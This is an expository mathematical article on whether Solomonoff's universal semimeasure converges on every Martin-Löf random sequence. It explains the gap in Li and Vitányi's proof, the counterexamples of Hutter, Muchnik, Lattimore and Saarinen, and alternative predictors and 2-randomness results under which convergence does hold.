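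### The theorem as printed

The claim is Theorem 5.2.2 in the second edition (1997) of Li and Vitányi's textbook. It is also Theorem 10 in the journal version (2000) of their article on minimum description length, and Theorem 7 in the preprint. Let μ be a computable measure that gives every finite string a positive probability, and fix the length of y. Then, as x grows, M(y|x)/μ(y|x) tends to 1 with μ-probability one. Vitányi and Li add that the sequences on which this happens "are precisely the μ-random sequences".

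This combines three claims, which need separate proofs:

- The ratio tends to 1 with probability one.
- The ratio tends to 1 on every random sequence.
- The ratio tends to 1 only on random sequences.

The claim about probability one is Gács's theorem, and it is correct if y is the continuation that occurs. Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, calls the printed wording "quite misleading" because it omits this condition. The worn coin shows why the condition is needed.

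The claim about every random sequence matters most for prediction. Vitányi and Li rely on it to argue that one can predict by choosing the most compressible continuation.

### The unsupported step

Their proof is only a paragraph long, and most of it is the martingale proof of Gács's theorem. It runs as follows.

1. Zₙ meets the conditions of Doob's convergence theorem.
2. By Doob's theorem, there is a set A of sequences with μ(A) = 1 on which Zₙ has a finite limit.
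3. "These are the μ-random ω's", by a corollary in the textbook.
4. The limit is positive, so the ratio of the two forecasts for the next m bits tends to 1.

The gap is in step 3. This step relies on Levin's criterion that a sequence is random if and only if Zₙ is bounded, which the article states as a lemma. The criterion shows that every sequence in A is random, because numbers with a finite limit are bounded. But the proof needs the reverse, that Zₙ has a limit on every random sequence, and Vitányi and Li offer no argument for this. A and the set of random sequences both have probability one, but this does not close the gap, because they could still differ by a set of probability zero.

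A bounded sequence need not have a limit. For example, 2 + (−1)ⁿ alternates between 1 and 3 forever. Forecasts can behave the same way. Suppose the coin is fair, and a predictor gives the bit that occurs a probability of 3/4 at every odd step and 1/3 at every even step. Its capital grows by a factor of (3/4)/(1/2) = 1.5 at odd steps and shrinks by a factor of (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 at even steps. Starting from 1, the capital alternates between 1.5 and 1, so it stays bounded above and below, as Levin's criterion and dominance require, but the forecasts never approach ½.

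The theorem could be true even if Zₙ had no limit on some random sequence, because a limit is sufficient for the forecasts to converge but not necessary. For example, the function 2 + sin(√n) oscillates forever, but ever more slowly, so the ratio of neighbouring values tends to 1. The gap in the proof therefore leaves open whether M converges on every random sequence.

There is another reason to doubt step 3. Replacing M with another universal semimeasure multiplies Zₙ by a factor that stays between two positive constants. This cannot change whether Zₙ is bounded, so the set of random sequences is the same for every universal semimeasure. But the factor may keep moving between the two constants, which can change whether Zₙ has a limit, so the set A could depend on which universal semimeasure we choose. To derive convergence from boundedness, a proof would have to use more about M than the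 bounds on Zₙ.

The printed proof doesn't address the claim that the ratio tends to 1 only on random sequences. It derives the limit of the ratio of forecasts from the limit of Zₙ, but this claim requires deriving a bound on Zₙ from the limit of the ratio. Such a bound doesn't follow in general, because the numbers 1, 2, 3, … grow without bound although the ratio of each to the one before it tends to 1. In 2003 Hutter thought the claim was probably wrong, and Hutter and Muchnik later stated that it fails for every universal semimeasure.

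### Vovk's theorem for computable predictors

If the predictor with forecasts of 3/4 and 1/3 were a computable measure, it could not continue this pattern on a random sequence. A program could calculate each forecast and determine the next bit, which is always the one with the higher forecast at odd steps and the one with the lower forecast at even steps. The sequence would then be computable, and no computable sequence is random for a fair coin.

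Vladimir Vovk proved a general result of this kind in 1987. As Hutter reports it, if μ and ρ are both computable and a sequence is random for both, then the ratio of their forecasts for the bit that occurs tends to 1 along that sequence. Two coins with θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.6 don't contradict this, because a sequence random for both would need a long-run frequency of heads equal to both 0.5 and 0.6, which is impossible. Randomness for both measures is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. For example, Laplace's forecasts converge to ½ on sequences that are random for a fair coin, even though those sequences are not random for Laplace's mixture, which gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly ½.

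If ρ dominates μ, as M does, every sequence that is random for μ is also random for ρ, since M/ρ is at most a constant times M/μ. In this case Hutter and Muchnik show how to turn the bound on expected errors into a statement about single sequences. The Hellinger distances between the forecasts of ρ and μ have an expected sum of at most ln(1/w), so the chance that their sum exceeds 2^m·ln(1/w) is at most 2^(−m). A program can compute the distances one by one and, for each m, list the strings on which the running total exceeds this level. These lists form a Martin-Löf test. Every sequence that is random for μ passes the test, so the sum along it is finite and the distances tend to zero.

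If M were computable, Vovk's theorem would prove that M converges on every random sequence. The theorem also requires the sequence to be random for M, but this condition would hold automatically, because Levin's criterion with M in place of μ requires only that M/M be bounded. However, M is not computable, and the argument with the running total fails because estimates of M's forecasts can go down as well as up. A program might list a string when its estimate of the running total passes 2^m·ln(1/w), but it can't remove the string if later estimates put the total below that threshold.

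Doob's argument has the same problem. Its second gambler has to know when Zₙ is below 1 and when it is above 2. A program can eventually confirm that Zₙ is above 2 from its lower bounds on M(x), but it can never confirm that Zₙ is below 1, because those bounds might still rise. The second gambler's strategy is well defined and is enough to prove convergence with probability one, but no program can carry it out. If Zₙ oscillates forever on some sequence, this gambler becomes infinitely rich, but that doesn't show that the sequence fails an effective test.

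Hutter and Muchnik describe Vovk's result as slightly too weak to prove that M converges on all random sequences, and they say it may be impossible to improve.

### The question reopened

In a two-page note for the 2003 Conference on Learning Theory, Hutter asked whether the textbook result was true and offered 128 euros for a solution. He pointed out that Li and Vitányi had gone from a bounded Zₙ to a convergent one without proving that step, and wrote that it "may indeed be wrong". Convergence was an open question both in difference and in ratio.

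In the same note, Hutter says he had already shown that the standard attempts at a proof must fail if they use nothing about M except dominance. He had shown this using a more flexible definition of randomness, which includes Martin-Löf's as a special case, and he took it as a sign that the problem might be hard. Hutter and Muchnik answered the question within about a year. They called the printed proof "erroneous" and constructed a universal semimeasure that fails to converge on a random sequence.

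## Random sequences on which M does not converge

Hutter and Muchnik construct a counterexample using a fair coin. They start with an arbitrary universal semimeasure M and construct a sequence α that is random for the coin. They then construct a semimeasure ν whose forecasts along α never converge, and mix it with a little of M. The mixture, M′, is also universal, but at about a quarter of all steps along α it gives the next bit a probability of at least 2/3.

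### The leftmost random sequence

We build α one bit at a time. Let x be the first n−1 bits. The n-th bit is 0 if M(x0) ≤ 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise.

This rule keeps M(α₁…αₙ) at or below 2^(−n) for every n. If the n-th bit is 0, the bound holds because the rule chooses 0 only when M(x0) is at most 2^(−n). If the n-th bit is 1, then M(x0) is more than 2^(−n). By the previous step, M(x) is at most 2^(−n+1), which is twice 2^(−n). Since M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x), M(x1) is less than 2^(−n).

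So the ratio Zₙ of M's probability to the fair coin's probability never exceeds 1 along α. By Levin's criterion, α is random for the fair coin, and its randomness deficiency is at most 0 bits.

If we order sequences alphabetically, with 0 before 1, then α is the first sequence along which M never exceeds the coin's probability, 2^(−n) for the first n bits. Any earlier sequence has a 0 where it first differs from α, and M exceeds 2^(−n) at that point. Hutter and Muchnik therefore describe α as, in a sense, the leftmost random sequence.

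No program can print α, but a program can approximate it. At stage t, the program applies the same rule with the lower bounds on M that it has found so far. These bounds only rise, so the first bit that changes between one stage and the next always changes from 0 to 1. Later bits may change either way. The approximations therefore only move later in alphabetical order, and each initial part of the approximation changes finitely often before it matches α. Read as the binary fraction 0.α₁α₂α₃…, α is a number that a program can approximate from below but not from above.

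### A semimeasure that stops at α

The sequences that begin with a string x of length n correspond to an interval of real numbers with length 2^(−n). ν(x) is the length of the part of this interval to the left of α, so ν is the fair coin's measure with everything to the right of α removed. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*, give the example of a stage when the approximation to α is 101, or 5/8. At that stage ν gives 1/2 to the string 0, 1/8 to the string 1 and 0 to the string 11. A program can approximate α from below, so it can also approximate ν from below.

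If the next bit of α after a prefix x is 0, every sequence that begins with x1 lies to the right of α, so ν(x1) = 0 and ν predicts the 0 with certainty. If the next bit is 1, every sequence that begins with x0 lies to the left of α. The set of these sequences keeps its full probability, while the set of those that begin with x1 loses some, so ν gives the 1 a probability below ½. Lattimore and Hutter note that this probability is even below 1/3 if a 0 comes after the 1.

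A gambler starts with capital equal to ν's total probability and bets on each bit at fair-coin odds, dividing the capital in ν's proportions. After n bits of α, the capital is ν(α₁…αₙ)/2^(−n). This is the share of the current interval that lies to the left of α, which equals the binary fraction 0.αₙ₊₁αₙ₊₂… formed by the remaining bits. If those bits begin 011010010, the capital is about 0.41. It doubles to 0.82 after the 0, then falls to 0.64 and 0.28 after the two 1s. The capital never exceeds 1, but it does not converge, because α contains infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s.

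The sequence α can be random even though ν gives probability 1 to every 0 in it, because no program can tell when ν(x1) is exactly 0. A gambler who could tell would stake everything on 0 at those steps and win every time. A program can compute only lower bounds on ν(x1), and a bound that is 0 now may rise later, when the approximations to α move further right.

### A universal semimeasure that fails on α

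On its own, ν is not universal, since it gives some strings probability zero. Hutter and Muchnik therefore add a small share of M:

M′(x) = (1 − γ)·ν(x) + γ·M(x), with 0 < γ < 1/5.

M′ is universal because it is a semimeasure approximable from below and it dominates everything that M dominates, with constants smaller by a factor of γ.

Suppose that the next two bits of α after x are 01, and that the 0 is the n-th bit. Three facts about x are enough for the proof:

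- ν(x0) = ν(x), because ν(x1) = 0.
- ν(x) ≥ 2^(−n−1), because every sequence that begins with x00 lies to the left of α.
- M(x) ≤ 2^(−n+1), by the construction of α.

Together, the last two give M(x) ≤ 4ν(x). The probability that M′ gives to the 0 is then

M′(0|x) ≥ (1−γ)·ν(x) / ((1−γ)·ν(x) + 4γ·ν(x)) = (1−γ)/(1+3γ).

For γ = 1/9 this is (8/9)/(12/9) = 2/3. The coin's probability is ½, so M′ is off by at least 1/6.

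The 1 after the 0 keeps ν(x) from being too small. If a long run of 0s followed instead, ν would still assign probability 1 to the next 0, but ν(x) could be so far below M(x) that it would hardly affect M′.

Hutter and Muchnik say only that the string 01 begins at a non-vanishing fraction of positions in α. That fraction is a quarter because, as Lattimore and Hutter recall, every sequence random for the fair coin is normal, meaning that each string of length k appears with a long-run frequency of 2^(−k). The forecasts of M′ therefore do not converge to ½ on α, either in difference or in ratio. Rescaling them to sum to 1 can only raise the probability of 0 further above ½, so it does not restore convergence.

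This shows that not every universal semimeasure converges on every random sequence, but the failure is shown only for semimeasures like M′. With γ = 1/9, M′ gives at least 8/9 of its weight to a component designed to spoil its forecasts on α. A more natural M might still converge on every random sequence.

### Why Solomonoff's theorem survives

Solomonoff's theorem also applies to M′, but it allows convergence to fail on a set of sequences with probability zero, and α is in that set. Infinitely many of the squared errors along α are at least 1/36, so their sum is infinite. This is consistent with the theorem because Solomonoff bounded the average of this sum over all sequences, weighted by their probability, and a single sequence of probability zero contributes nothing to that average.

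We can also estimate how unlikely real coin tosses are to behave like α for long. Where α continues with 01, the Hellinger distance between the forecasts of M′ and the coin is at least 0.0288. These distances add up to about 7,200 after a million steps. Hutter and Muchnik's tail bound for Solomonoff's setting implies that the chance of a total this large is at most about e^(−3,600), times a constant that does not depend on the number of tosses.

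Perhaps more surprisingly, M′ errs at each 01 by giving *more* than the true probability to the bit that occurs, so its logarithmic loss there is lower than the coin's by at least log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. Over a million steps, this reduction adds up to more than 100,000 bits. But M′(α₁…αₙ) never exceeds 2^(−n), because neither ν nor M does along α. The total loss of M′ is therefore never below the coin's, and its extra loss at other steps must at least cancel the reduction.

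Many of the losses occur at the 1s. If the n-th bit is 1, then M(x0) is more than 2^(−n) and M(x1) is less, while ν(x0) equals 2^(−n) and ν(x1) is smaller, so M′ assigns the 1 a probability below ½. If the next bit is 0, ν(x1) is less than half of 2^(−n), and for γ = 1/9 the probability M′ assigns to the 1 is below 5/14, or about 0.36. At each such step, M′ loses at least 0.485 bits more than the coin does. The strings 10 and 01 alternate in any sequence, so these losses recur as often as the gains.

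By dominance, the total loss of M′ also exceeds the coin's by at most a constant, so gains and losses must balance to within a constant over any number of steps. Li and Vitányi overlooked this possibility in their proof when they inferred from the boundedness of Zₙ that it converges.

### A smaller contamination

The proof above requires M′ to consist mostly of ν. Hutter and Muchnik first published this proof in 2004, in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*. The journal version also gives a second proof, in which the added semimeasure can have arbitrarily small weight.

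It uses the same α and a simpler gambler, who again plays against a fair coin. After an even number of bits, the gambler's capital is 1 if the string so far is the beginning of α or of any of its approximations, and 0 otherwise. After an odd number of bits, it is the average of the capital after a further 0 and the capital after a further 1. The gambler never needs better than fair odds to have these amounts, but sometimes discards money. A program can approximate the capital from below because it can list the approximations to α.

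The capital along α is 1 after every even number of bits. Suppose an even-numbered bit of α is 0. No approximation has ever had a 1 there with the same bits before it, since that would place it to the right of α. The capital just before this bit is therefore the average of 1 and 0, which is ½, and it returns to 1 after the 0. This happens at about half of the even positions, so the capital oscillates forever.

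Multiplying this capital by the coin's probability gives a semimeasure q that is approximable from below. Let M″ = (M + γq)/(1+γ) for any γ > 0. If the forecasts of M converge to ½ along α, the ratio of M to the coin's probability changes by less and less at each step, because it is bounded. The same ratio for q keeps jumping between ½ and 1. So the ratio for M″ keeps jumping too, and the forecasts of M″ can't converge.

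At least one of M and M″ therefore fails to converge on α. Because γ is small, the proof doesn't determine which. M may converge while the contamination prevents M″ from converging, or M may already oscillate in a way that cancels the oscillation of q.

If M does converge on α, a small γ may also leave only a small error. At the steps where the capital of q doubles, the argument guarantees that M″ gives the 0 at least about ½ + γ/4 in the long run, which is 0.5025 for γ = 0.01. This is enough to refute convergence. The argument also shows that even if some universal semimeasure converged on every random sequence, some others that differ from it by an arbitrarily small admixture would not.

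### No universal mixture converges on every random sequence

Hutter and Muchnik left open whether some universal semimeasure converges on all random sequences, and expected that any such semimeasure would have interesting additional structure. Lattimore and Hutter ruled this out for universal mixtures in 2013 (journal version 2015). They showed that for every universal mixture M, there is a sequence random for the fair coin along which the probability M assigns to the next bit does not converge to ½.

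The theorem requires the mixture's weights to be positive and approximable from below, but it holds for any such weights and any ordering of the semimeasures. By the result of Wood and colleagues, it also covers the coin-flip construction with any universal monotone machine. It does not cover universal semimeasures that satisfy the definition by dominance but are not mixtures. Lattimore and Hutter say that they do not consider these, and they list whether a convergent one exists as an open problem.

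The sequence is again α, which is built from the specific M. Different mixtures may have different α's, so the theorem does not provide one random sequence on which all mixtures fail to converge.

#### Forecasts that do not add up to 1

Lattimore and Hutter first give a short proof of a weaker theorem, that the forecasts for 0 and for 1 can't both converge to ½ along α. The proof uses a pruned copy of M, which equals M on every string whose 1s all occur where the rule for α allows them, and is 0 on all other strings. A program can approximate this copy from below, because it can confirm that M(x0) > 2^(−n). The copy is therefore one of the components of M, with some weight v.

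Along α the copy always agrees with M, so it makes up the same fraction v of M(x) at every step. But where the next bit is 0, the copy gives 1 no probability, and what M would have given to 1 is simply lost. So M(0|x) and M(1|x) add up to at most 1 − v·M(1|x). The fair coin is another component of M, and if its weight is w, it keeps M(1|x) at or above w/2 along α. Hence

M(0|x) + M(1|x) ≤ 1 − vw/2

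wherever α has a 0, which is at half of all positions.

This also shows that M can keep losing probability along a random sequence. The guaranteed loss per step may be extremely small (less than 2^(−101) if v were 2^(−100), for example), but it does not shrink as the sequence gets longer, which is enough to prove the theorem. The proof does not settle whether M could still converge on the bit that occurs, with the missing probability coming entirely from the other bit.

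#### Why the other components cannot compensate

The theorem about the bit that occurs is much harder to prove. The semimeasure ν of Hutter and Muchnik is also a component of M, but its oscillations might not appear in M's forecasts, because the rest of M might oscillate in the opposite direction and cancel them. Lattimore and Hutter show that such cancellation would reveal too much about α.

Suppose that M does converge to ½ along α. Let u be the weight of ν in M, and take away half of it:

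N(x) = M(x) − (u/2)·ν(x).

N is still a universal mixture because ν keeps a positive weight. The proof requires M to be a mixture at this step because, if M were a universal semimeasure defined only by dominance, a program might not be able to approximate the difference from below.

The ratio N(α₁…αₙ)/2^(−n) compares N with the fair coin along α. Once n is large, the corresponding ratio for M hardly changes from one step to the next. The ratio for ν is the binary fraction formed by the remaining bits. It falls at every 1, and by more than ¼ at the last 1 of a run. To keep the ratio for M nearly constant, the ratio for N has to rise by about u/8 or more at that last 1, so the ratio for N would jump up just before α changes from 1 to 0.

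A program can detect such a rise, because N is approximable from below. If the ratio crossed some fixed level only at the end of each run, a program that saw the crossing could conclude that the next bit was 0. No single level works for every run, but the ratio stays between two positive constants. Lattimore and Hutter use this to choose a level c that the ratio crosses exactly at the last 1 in a non-negligible share of runs, and earlier in a share of runs that tends to zero.

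The argument uses this level to compress α. It starts with a copy of α in which every 0 revealed by the crossing is changed to a 1. To recover α, a program reads the copy and keeps every 0. When it reads a 1 at position n, it runs two searches in parallel. One looks for proof that M(x0) > 2^(−n), in which case the true bit is 1. The other looks for proof that the ratio for N has crossed c, in which case the true bit is 0. Apart from the rare exceptions, exactly one search succeeds. A separate list marks the exceptions, and the number of bits it needs per bit of α tends to zero.

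The copy has more 1s than 0s at infinitely many lengths, by a margin that does not shrink, and a string with unequal frequencies has a shorter description. For example, if the substitution works in 4% of the runs, it turns an extra 1% of the bits into 1s, because runs of 1s end at a quarter of all positions. A string with 51% 1s needs about 0.9997 bits per symbol, which saves nearly 290 bits in every million.

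But α can't be compressed in this way. A program of k bits whose output begins with α₁…αₙ contributes about 2^(−k) to M(α₁…αₙ), and M(α₁…αₙ) is at most 2^(−n), so k can be smaller than n by at most a constant. This contradiction shows that M does not converge to ½ along α.

The proof is by contradiction, so it does not show how large M's errors are or at which steps they occur. For M′, Hutter and Muchnik's construction gives an error of at least 1/6 at known steps. Before Lattimore and Hutter's result, one could have argued for a particular universal machine on the ground that its M converged on every random sequence. Their result shows that no universal machine has this property.

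### Other coins

All these examples use a fair coin. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extends two of the three results to any computable measure μ whose forecasts stay between ε and 1 − ε for some fixed ε > 0. A coin with θ = 0.7 satisfies this condition, but the worn coin does not. The construction of α is the same except that it compares M(x0) with μ(x0) instead of 2^(−n).

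For every such μ, Saarinen obtains a universal semimeasure that fails to converge on a sequence random for μ. The theorem as worded promises one universal semimeasure that works for every μ, but the M′ in the proof depends on μ. The constructive version of the proof also needs a correction. To make M′ overestimate the probability of 0, one needs an upper limit on the ratio of μ(x) to μ(x00), where α continues with 01. That limit is 1/ε², and Saarinen instead uses 1/(1−ε)², which is a lower limit. With the right limit the proof works if

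γ/(1−γ) < ε³/(1−ε).

At ε = ½ this gives γ < 1/5, as in Hutter and Muchnik's proof. For ε = 0.29, which covers the coin with θ = 0.7, γ must be below about 0.033.

Saarinen also extends Lattimore and Hutter's weaker theorem: for every universal mixture and every such μ, there is a sequence random for μ on which the forecasts for 0 and 1 do not both converge. Whether the theorem about the bit that occurs extends in the same way remains open. (Saarinen sometimes describes these results as holding for every universal semimeasure, but the proofs cover only mixtures.)

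Convergence can fail on a μ-random sequence only if the environment μ has some randomness, so a restriction on μ is unavoidable. If μ puts all its probability on one computable sequence, that sequence is the only μ-random one, and every universal semimeasure converges on it by dominance alone.

### Convergence on sequences that are not random

Li and Vitányi also claimed that M converges *only* on random sequences. Hutter and Muchnik state the opposite as their Theorem 10, without giving a proof: for every universal semimeasure M, there are a computable measure μ and a sequence not random for μ along which M(αₙ|α₁…αₙ₋₁)/μ(αₙ|α₁…αₙ₋₁) tends to 1. (This α has nothing to do with the earlier one.)

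Lattimore and Hutter prove a version in which a single sequence works for every universal semimeasure, whether or not it is a mixture. Take a coin whose chance of heads on toss n is

½ + 1/(2√n).

The bias fades slowly. The chance of heads is 0.55 on toss 100 and 0.505 on toss 10,000. The coin's measure is computable, so by Solomonoff's theorem the forecasts of any given universal semimeasure converge to the coin's true chances with probability one. There are only countably many universal semimeasures, so with probability one this convergence holds for all of them along the same sequence of tosses. The chance of heads tends to ½, so along such a sequence the forecasts of every universal semimeasure converge to those of a fair coin.

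Yet with probability one the sequence is not random for a fair coin. A gambler who knows how the bias fades can bet on heads at fair odds, staking a smaller share of their money as the bias shrinks. The expected logarithm of the gambler's capital grows by about 1/(2n) on toss n. After n tosses these gains total about ½ ln n, so the capital typically grows like √n, or roughly a thousandfold over a million tosses. The gambler's strategy is computable, so M/λ, where λ is the fair coin's measure, also grows without bound, and by Levin's criterion the sequence is not random for the fair coin. Lattimore and Hutter reach the same conclusion from Vovk's criterion, by showing that the Hellinger distances between the two coins' forecasts sum to infinity.

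Forecasts converge as long as their errors tend to zero, but randomness also depends on how quickly the errors shrink. A bias of 1/(2√n) tends to zero, so the forecasts still converge, but it shrinks so slowly that a gambler can win an unbounded amount by betting on it.

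## Predictors and kinds of randomness for which convergence holds

M fails to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequences. To get convergence on every random sequence, we can either replace M with another predictor or require a stronger form of randomness.

### A mixture of measures only

Hutter and Muchnik start by leaving out of the mixture everything that is not a measure. Let ν₁, ν₂, … be a list of all semimeasures approximable from below. Their predictor D is

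D(x) = Σ i^(−6)·2^(−i)·νᵢ(x), summed over those i for which νᵢ is a measure.

Any measure that a program can approximate from below is computable. Once the lower bounds for all strings of length n add up to more than 0.999, each of them is within 0.001 of the true value, because the true values add up to exactly 1. This method fails for ν, the semimeasure that spoiled the forecasts of M′, because its total probability is the binary fraction 0.α₁α₂α₃…, which no program can approximate from above. Hutter and Muchnik point out that dividing ν by this total gives a measure, so ν loses probability only at the empty string. That unknown loss is enough to make its forecasts incomputable.

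### From an average to a single sequence

D dominates every computable measure, so its errors have a finite average total, just as M's do. We need a bound for each individual random sequence, and Hutter and Muchnik give a general method for finding one. Let F be a non-negative function of the whole sequence, such as a running total of errors, that a program can approximate from below as it reads the bits. Suppose the average of F under μ is at most A.

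Imagine a gambler whose capital after x is the average of F over all continuations of x, divided by A. The capital starts at 1 or less and the bets are fair. After n bits, it is at least F's running total so far, divided by A. A program can approximate this capital from below, so multiplying it by μ(x) gives one of the semimeasures that M dominates. On a sequence with randomness deficiency d, M/μ never exceeds 2^d, which limits the gambler's capital too. Hence

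F ≤ C·A·2^(K+d),

where K is the length of the shortest program for μ, F and A together, and C is a constant.

Each extra bit of deficiency doubles the bound. This is to be expected, since a quantity with average A can reach 1,000·A with a probability of one in a thousand. The bound doesn't apply to M, because no program can approximate from below the total distance between the forecasts of M and μ.

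### Why D converges

D isn't computable either, since no program can decide which of the νᵢ are measures. Let Dₖ be the mixture of only the measures among the first k semimeasures, rescaled to have total probability 1. A list of k yes-or-no answers specifies which semimeasures to include, so some program of roughly k bits computes Dₖ. We may be unable to find that program, but the bound requires only that it exists.

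Suppose μ is the j-th semimeasure on the list. Hutter and Muchnik first compare μ with Dⱼ. They had already bounded the average of the exponential of half the total Hellinger distance between the two, and they apply the conversion to this exponential. Taking logarithms turns the factor 2^d into a multiple of d, so the total Hellinger distance is at most about 1.4·d + 3j plus a constant.

The proof then goes from Dⱼ to D by adding one semimeasure at a time. Adding νₖ changes the mixture so little that the average total distance between Dₖ₋₁ and Dₖ is of order k^(−6)·2^(−k). The conversion multiplies this by about k²·2^k to account for the k answers, which leaves k^(−4). Chaining infinitely many such steps adds another factor of k², which leaves k^(−2), and the sum of these terms is finite. The weights in D were chosen to make this work. The total distance between Dⱼ and D is at most a constant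 times j^7·2^(j+d).

So D converges to μ in difference on every random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik leave open whether the on-sequence ratio also tends to 1.

The index j is typically of order 2^K(μ), so for K(μ) = 20 it is about a million, and the bound exceeds 2^1,000,000. Even the guarantee on the average total is much worse for D than for M, at about 727,000 against 14. Hutter and Muchnik call D's convergence with probability one as excellent as M's, but this is hard to reconcile with their observation that the bound is linear in j for D and logarithmic in j for M.

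### W, a mixture that a program can approximate

No program can approximate D from below, and Hutter and Muchnik suspect that no program can approximate it even with estimates that may both rise and fall. They therefore readmit some non-measures by using near-measures (which they call quasimeasures). A near-measure is either a measure or a function that, for some n, adds up like a measure on strings of up to n bits, has a total above 1 − 1/n, and is 0 on all longer strings.

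A program can convert any semimeasure on the list into a near-measure. It waits until its lower bounds for the strings of some length n add up to more than 1 − 1/n, copies them, assigns 0 to all longer strings, and then tries a larger n. If the semimeasure is a measure, the program keeps succeeding for larger n, and the copy equals the original in the limit. Otherwise there is a last n for which it succeeds, and the copy stays at 0 on all longer strings. For example, if the total of ν is just below 0.95, its copy is 0 on every string of 20 bits or more, because 1 − 1/20 = 0.95.

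W is the mixture of all these copies, with the same weights as in D, so it equals D plus the weighted copies of the non-measures. For any n, the first n of those copies are all 0 on a long enough string. The remaining copies have weights of order i^(−6)·2^(−i). Along a random sequence, νᵢ exceeds μ by a factor of order i²·2^d at most, which is too small to offset these weights. So W/D tends to 1 on every random sequence, and the forecasts of W converge to those of D and therefore to those of μ.

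Hutter and Muchnik could not establish any rate for the convergence of W to D. Their argument can't give a computable rate, because it depends on the lengths at which the copies of the non-measures become 0. If a program could calculate a length beyond which all such copies among the first k are 0, it could confirm that νᵢ is a measure by finding a longer string to which the copy of νᵢ gives positive probability. It could then list all computable measures and compute a mixture of them that converges on every computable sequence, which no computable predictor can do.

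### What W gives up

W dominates every computable measure, so Solomonoff's theorem and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem about the whole future still apply to it. But W is not universal. To prove this, Hutter and Muchnik apply a version of Putnam's construction to each Dₖ, which gives a computable sequence along which Dₖ(x) shrinks like 2^(−n), where n is the length of the prefix x. M(x) stays above a constant times k^(−2)·2^(−k), because a program for Dₖ can also be used to compute the sequence. The rest of W is at most of order 2^(−k)·M(x). On a long enough prefix, W(x)/M(x) is therefore at most of order k²·2^(−k), which is about 10^(−26) for k = 100. This bound tends to 0 as k grows, so no constant c > 0 satisfies W(x) ≥ c·M(x) for every x.

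For D, combining these constructions gives one sequence along which D(x) is at most of order n·2^(−√n)·M(x). That sequence is not random for any computable measure. If the data come from a computable μ, the loss of W relative to μ is still bounded, though the bound is much larger than M's.

### Predicting with one measure at a time

A mixture isn't the only way to get convergence on every random sequence. Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, predicts with whichever computable measure Q currently gives the best explanation of the data x, meaning that it minimises

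3K(Q) − log₂ Q(x).

In this score, K(Q) − log₂ Q(x) is the length of a two-part description of x, which consists of a program for Q followed by a code for x based on Q. The remaining 2K(Q) is an extra penalty for complicated measures.

Along a sequence that is random for μ, the score of μ stays within a constant of −log₂ M(x). No two-part description can be shorter than −log₂ M(x) by more than a constant, so the extra penalty rules out all but finitely many measures. If the sequence is not random for a remaining measure Q, then M(x)/Q(x) tends to infinity and Q eventually scores worse than μ. This leaves only measures for which the sequence is random, and by Vovk's theorem their forecasts converge to those of μ.

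Milovanov also bounds the sum of squared errors along the sequence, by order (K(μ) + d)·2^((3K(μ)+d)/2). With K(μ) = 20 and d = 10, this is about 10^12, up to a constant factor. The exponential factor counts the measures that might become the best explanation at some point in the sequence. Milovanov knows of no sequence on which exponentially many measures do so, and hopes for a polynomial bound.

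This predictor is also incomputable, since it converges on every computable sequence. Like D, it uses only measures. W includes non-measures that eventually drop out, whereas those in M never do, and Hutter and Muchnik's counterexample relies on one of them.

### Randomness relative to a class of coins

We can also keep the mixture and change which sequences count as random. Hutter replaces M in Levin's criterion with a mixture ξ over any countable class of predictors. A smaller class can be used to detect fewer patterns, so more sequences count as random. For classes of coins, he found that ξ converges to μ on all sequences that are random in this sense if and only if the class is dense, meaning that for any two numbers from 0 to 1, some coin in the class has a bias between them.

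A class of two coins shows the problem with gaps. Let the coins have probability of heads θ = 0.3 and θ = 0.7, with weight ½ each, and let the sequence alternate between heads and tails forever, starting with heads. After each pair of tosses, the data have the same probability under both coins. After an extra head, they are 7/3 times as probable under the 0.7 coin as under the 0.3 coin. So ξ never exceeds the 0.3 coin's probability by a factor of more than (1 + 7/3)/2 = 5/3, and the sequence counts as random for that coin. By the same reasoning, it counts as random for the 0.7 coin. But ξ's probability for heads alternates between 0.5 and 0.58 forever. No predictor could converge for both coins on this sequence, since its forecasts would have to converge to both 0.3 and 0.7.

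Adding a fair coin to the class removes this example. The fair coin gives each pair of tosses a probability of 0.25, while the 0.3 coin gives it 0.21, so the ratio of the probabilities they give the whole sequence grows without bound as the sequence gets longer. But a similar sequence with about 40% heads still fits in the gap between 0.3 and 0.5.

If the class contains every fraction between 0 and 1 as a bias, it has no gaps. Whenever the frequency of heads keeps returning to some value away from 0.3, a coin with a bias near that value gives the sequence a probability that exceeds the 0.3 coin's by an unbounded factor. This can't happen on a sequence that counts as random for the 0.3 coin, so the frequency must tend to 0.3, and ξ shifts its weight to biases close to 0.3.

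This result doesn't transfer to M. The sequence that repeats the block 1001001000 forever counts as random for the 0.3 coin relative to this class, because no coin predicts it better by more than a constant factor. But M learns the block, so its predictions don't converge to 0.3. Hutter and Muchnik still think that some notion of denseness for more general classes could be a promising way to characterise convergence.

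### Sequences on which M itself converges

For M, we need a stricter notion of randomness, called 2-randomness. It is defined using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever halts. A sequence is 2-random for μ if it passes every Martin-Löf test for μ, including tests that use the oracle. As with Martin-Löf randomness, a sequence drawn from μ is 2-random with probability one.

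With the oracle, a program can calculate M(x) to any accuracy by using it to check whether the lower bounds on M(x) ever rise above a given number. (More generally, Hutter shows that the oracle makes computable exactly those functions that a program can approximate with estimates that may rise or fall.) The program can then also calculate M's forecasts and the running total of their Hellinger distances from μ. The attempt to extend Vovk's theorem to M lacked a way to do this. The strings on which the total exceeds 2^m·ln(1/w) therefore form a test, and every 2-random sequence passes it. Every universal semimeasure therefore converges to μ in difference on every sequence that is 2-random for μ.

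The second gambler in Doob's proof can also use the oracle, so Zₙ has a limit on these sequences and the on-sequence ratio tends to 1. One direction of Li and Vitányi's theorem therefore holds with "2-random" in place of "Martin-Löf random". The sequence α is not a counterexample because it is not 2-random. The oracle makes α computable, so a test can reject every sequence that begins with α's first m bits. Chaitin's Omega is not 2-random for the same reason.

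The exponential bound gives a rate too. Applying the conversion with the oracle, we find that the total Hellinger distance between M and μ is at most

ln(1/w) + 1.4·(K(μ) + d)

plus a constant, where d is now the deficiency relative to the oracle. With K(μ) = 20 and d = 10, this is about 55 plus the constant. On these sequences M has a far better guarantee than D.

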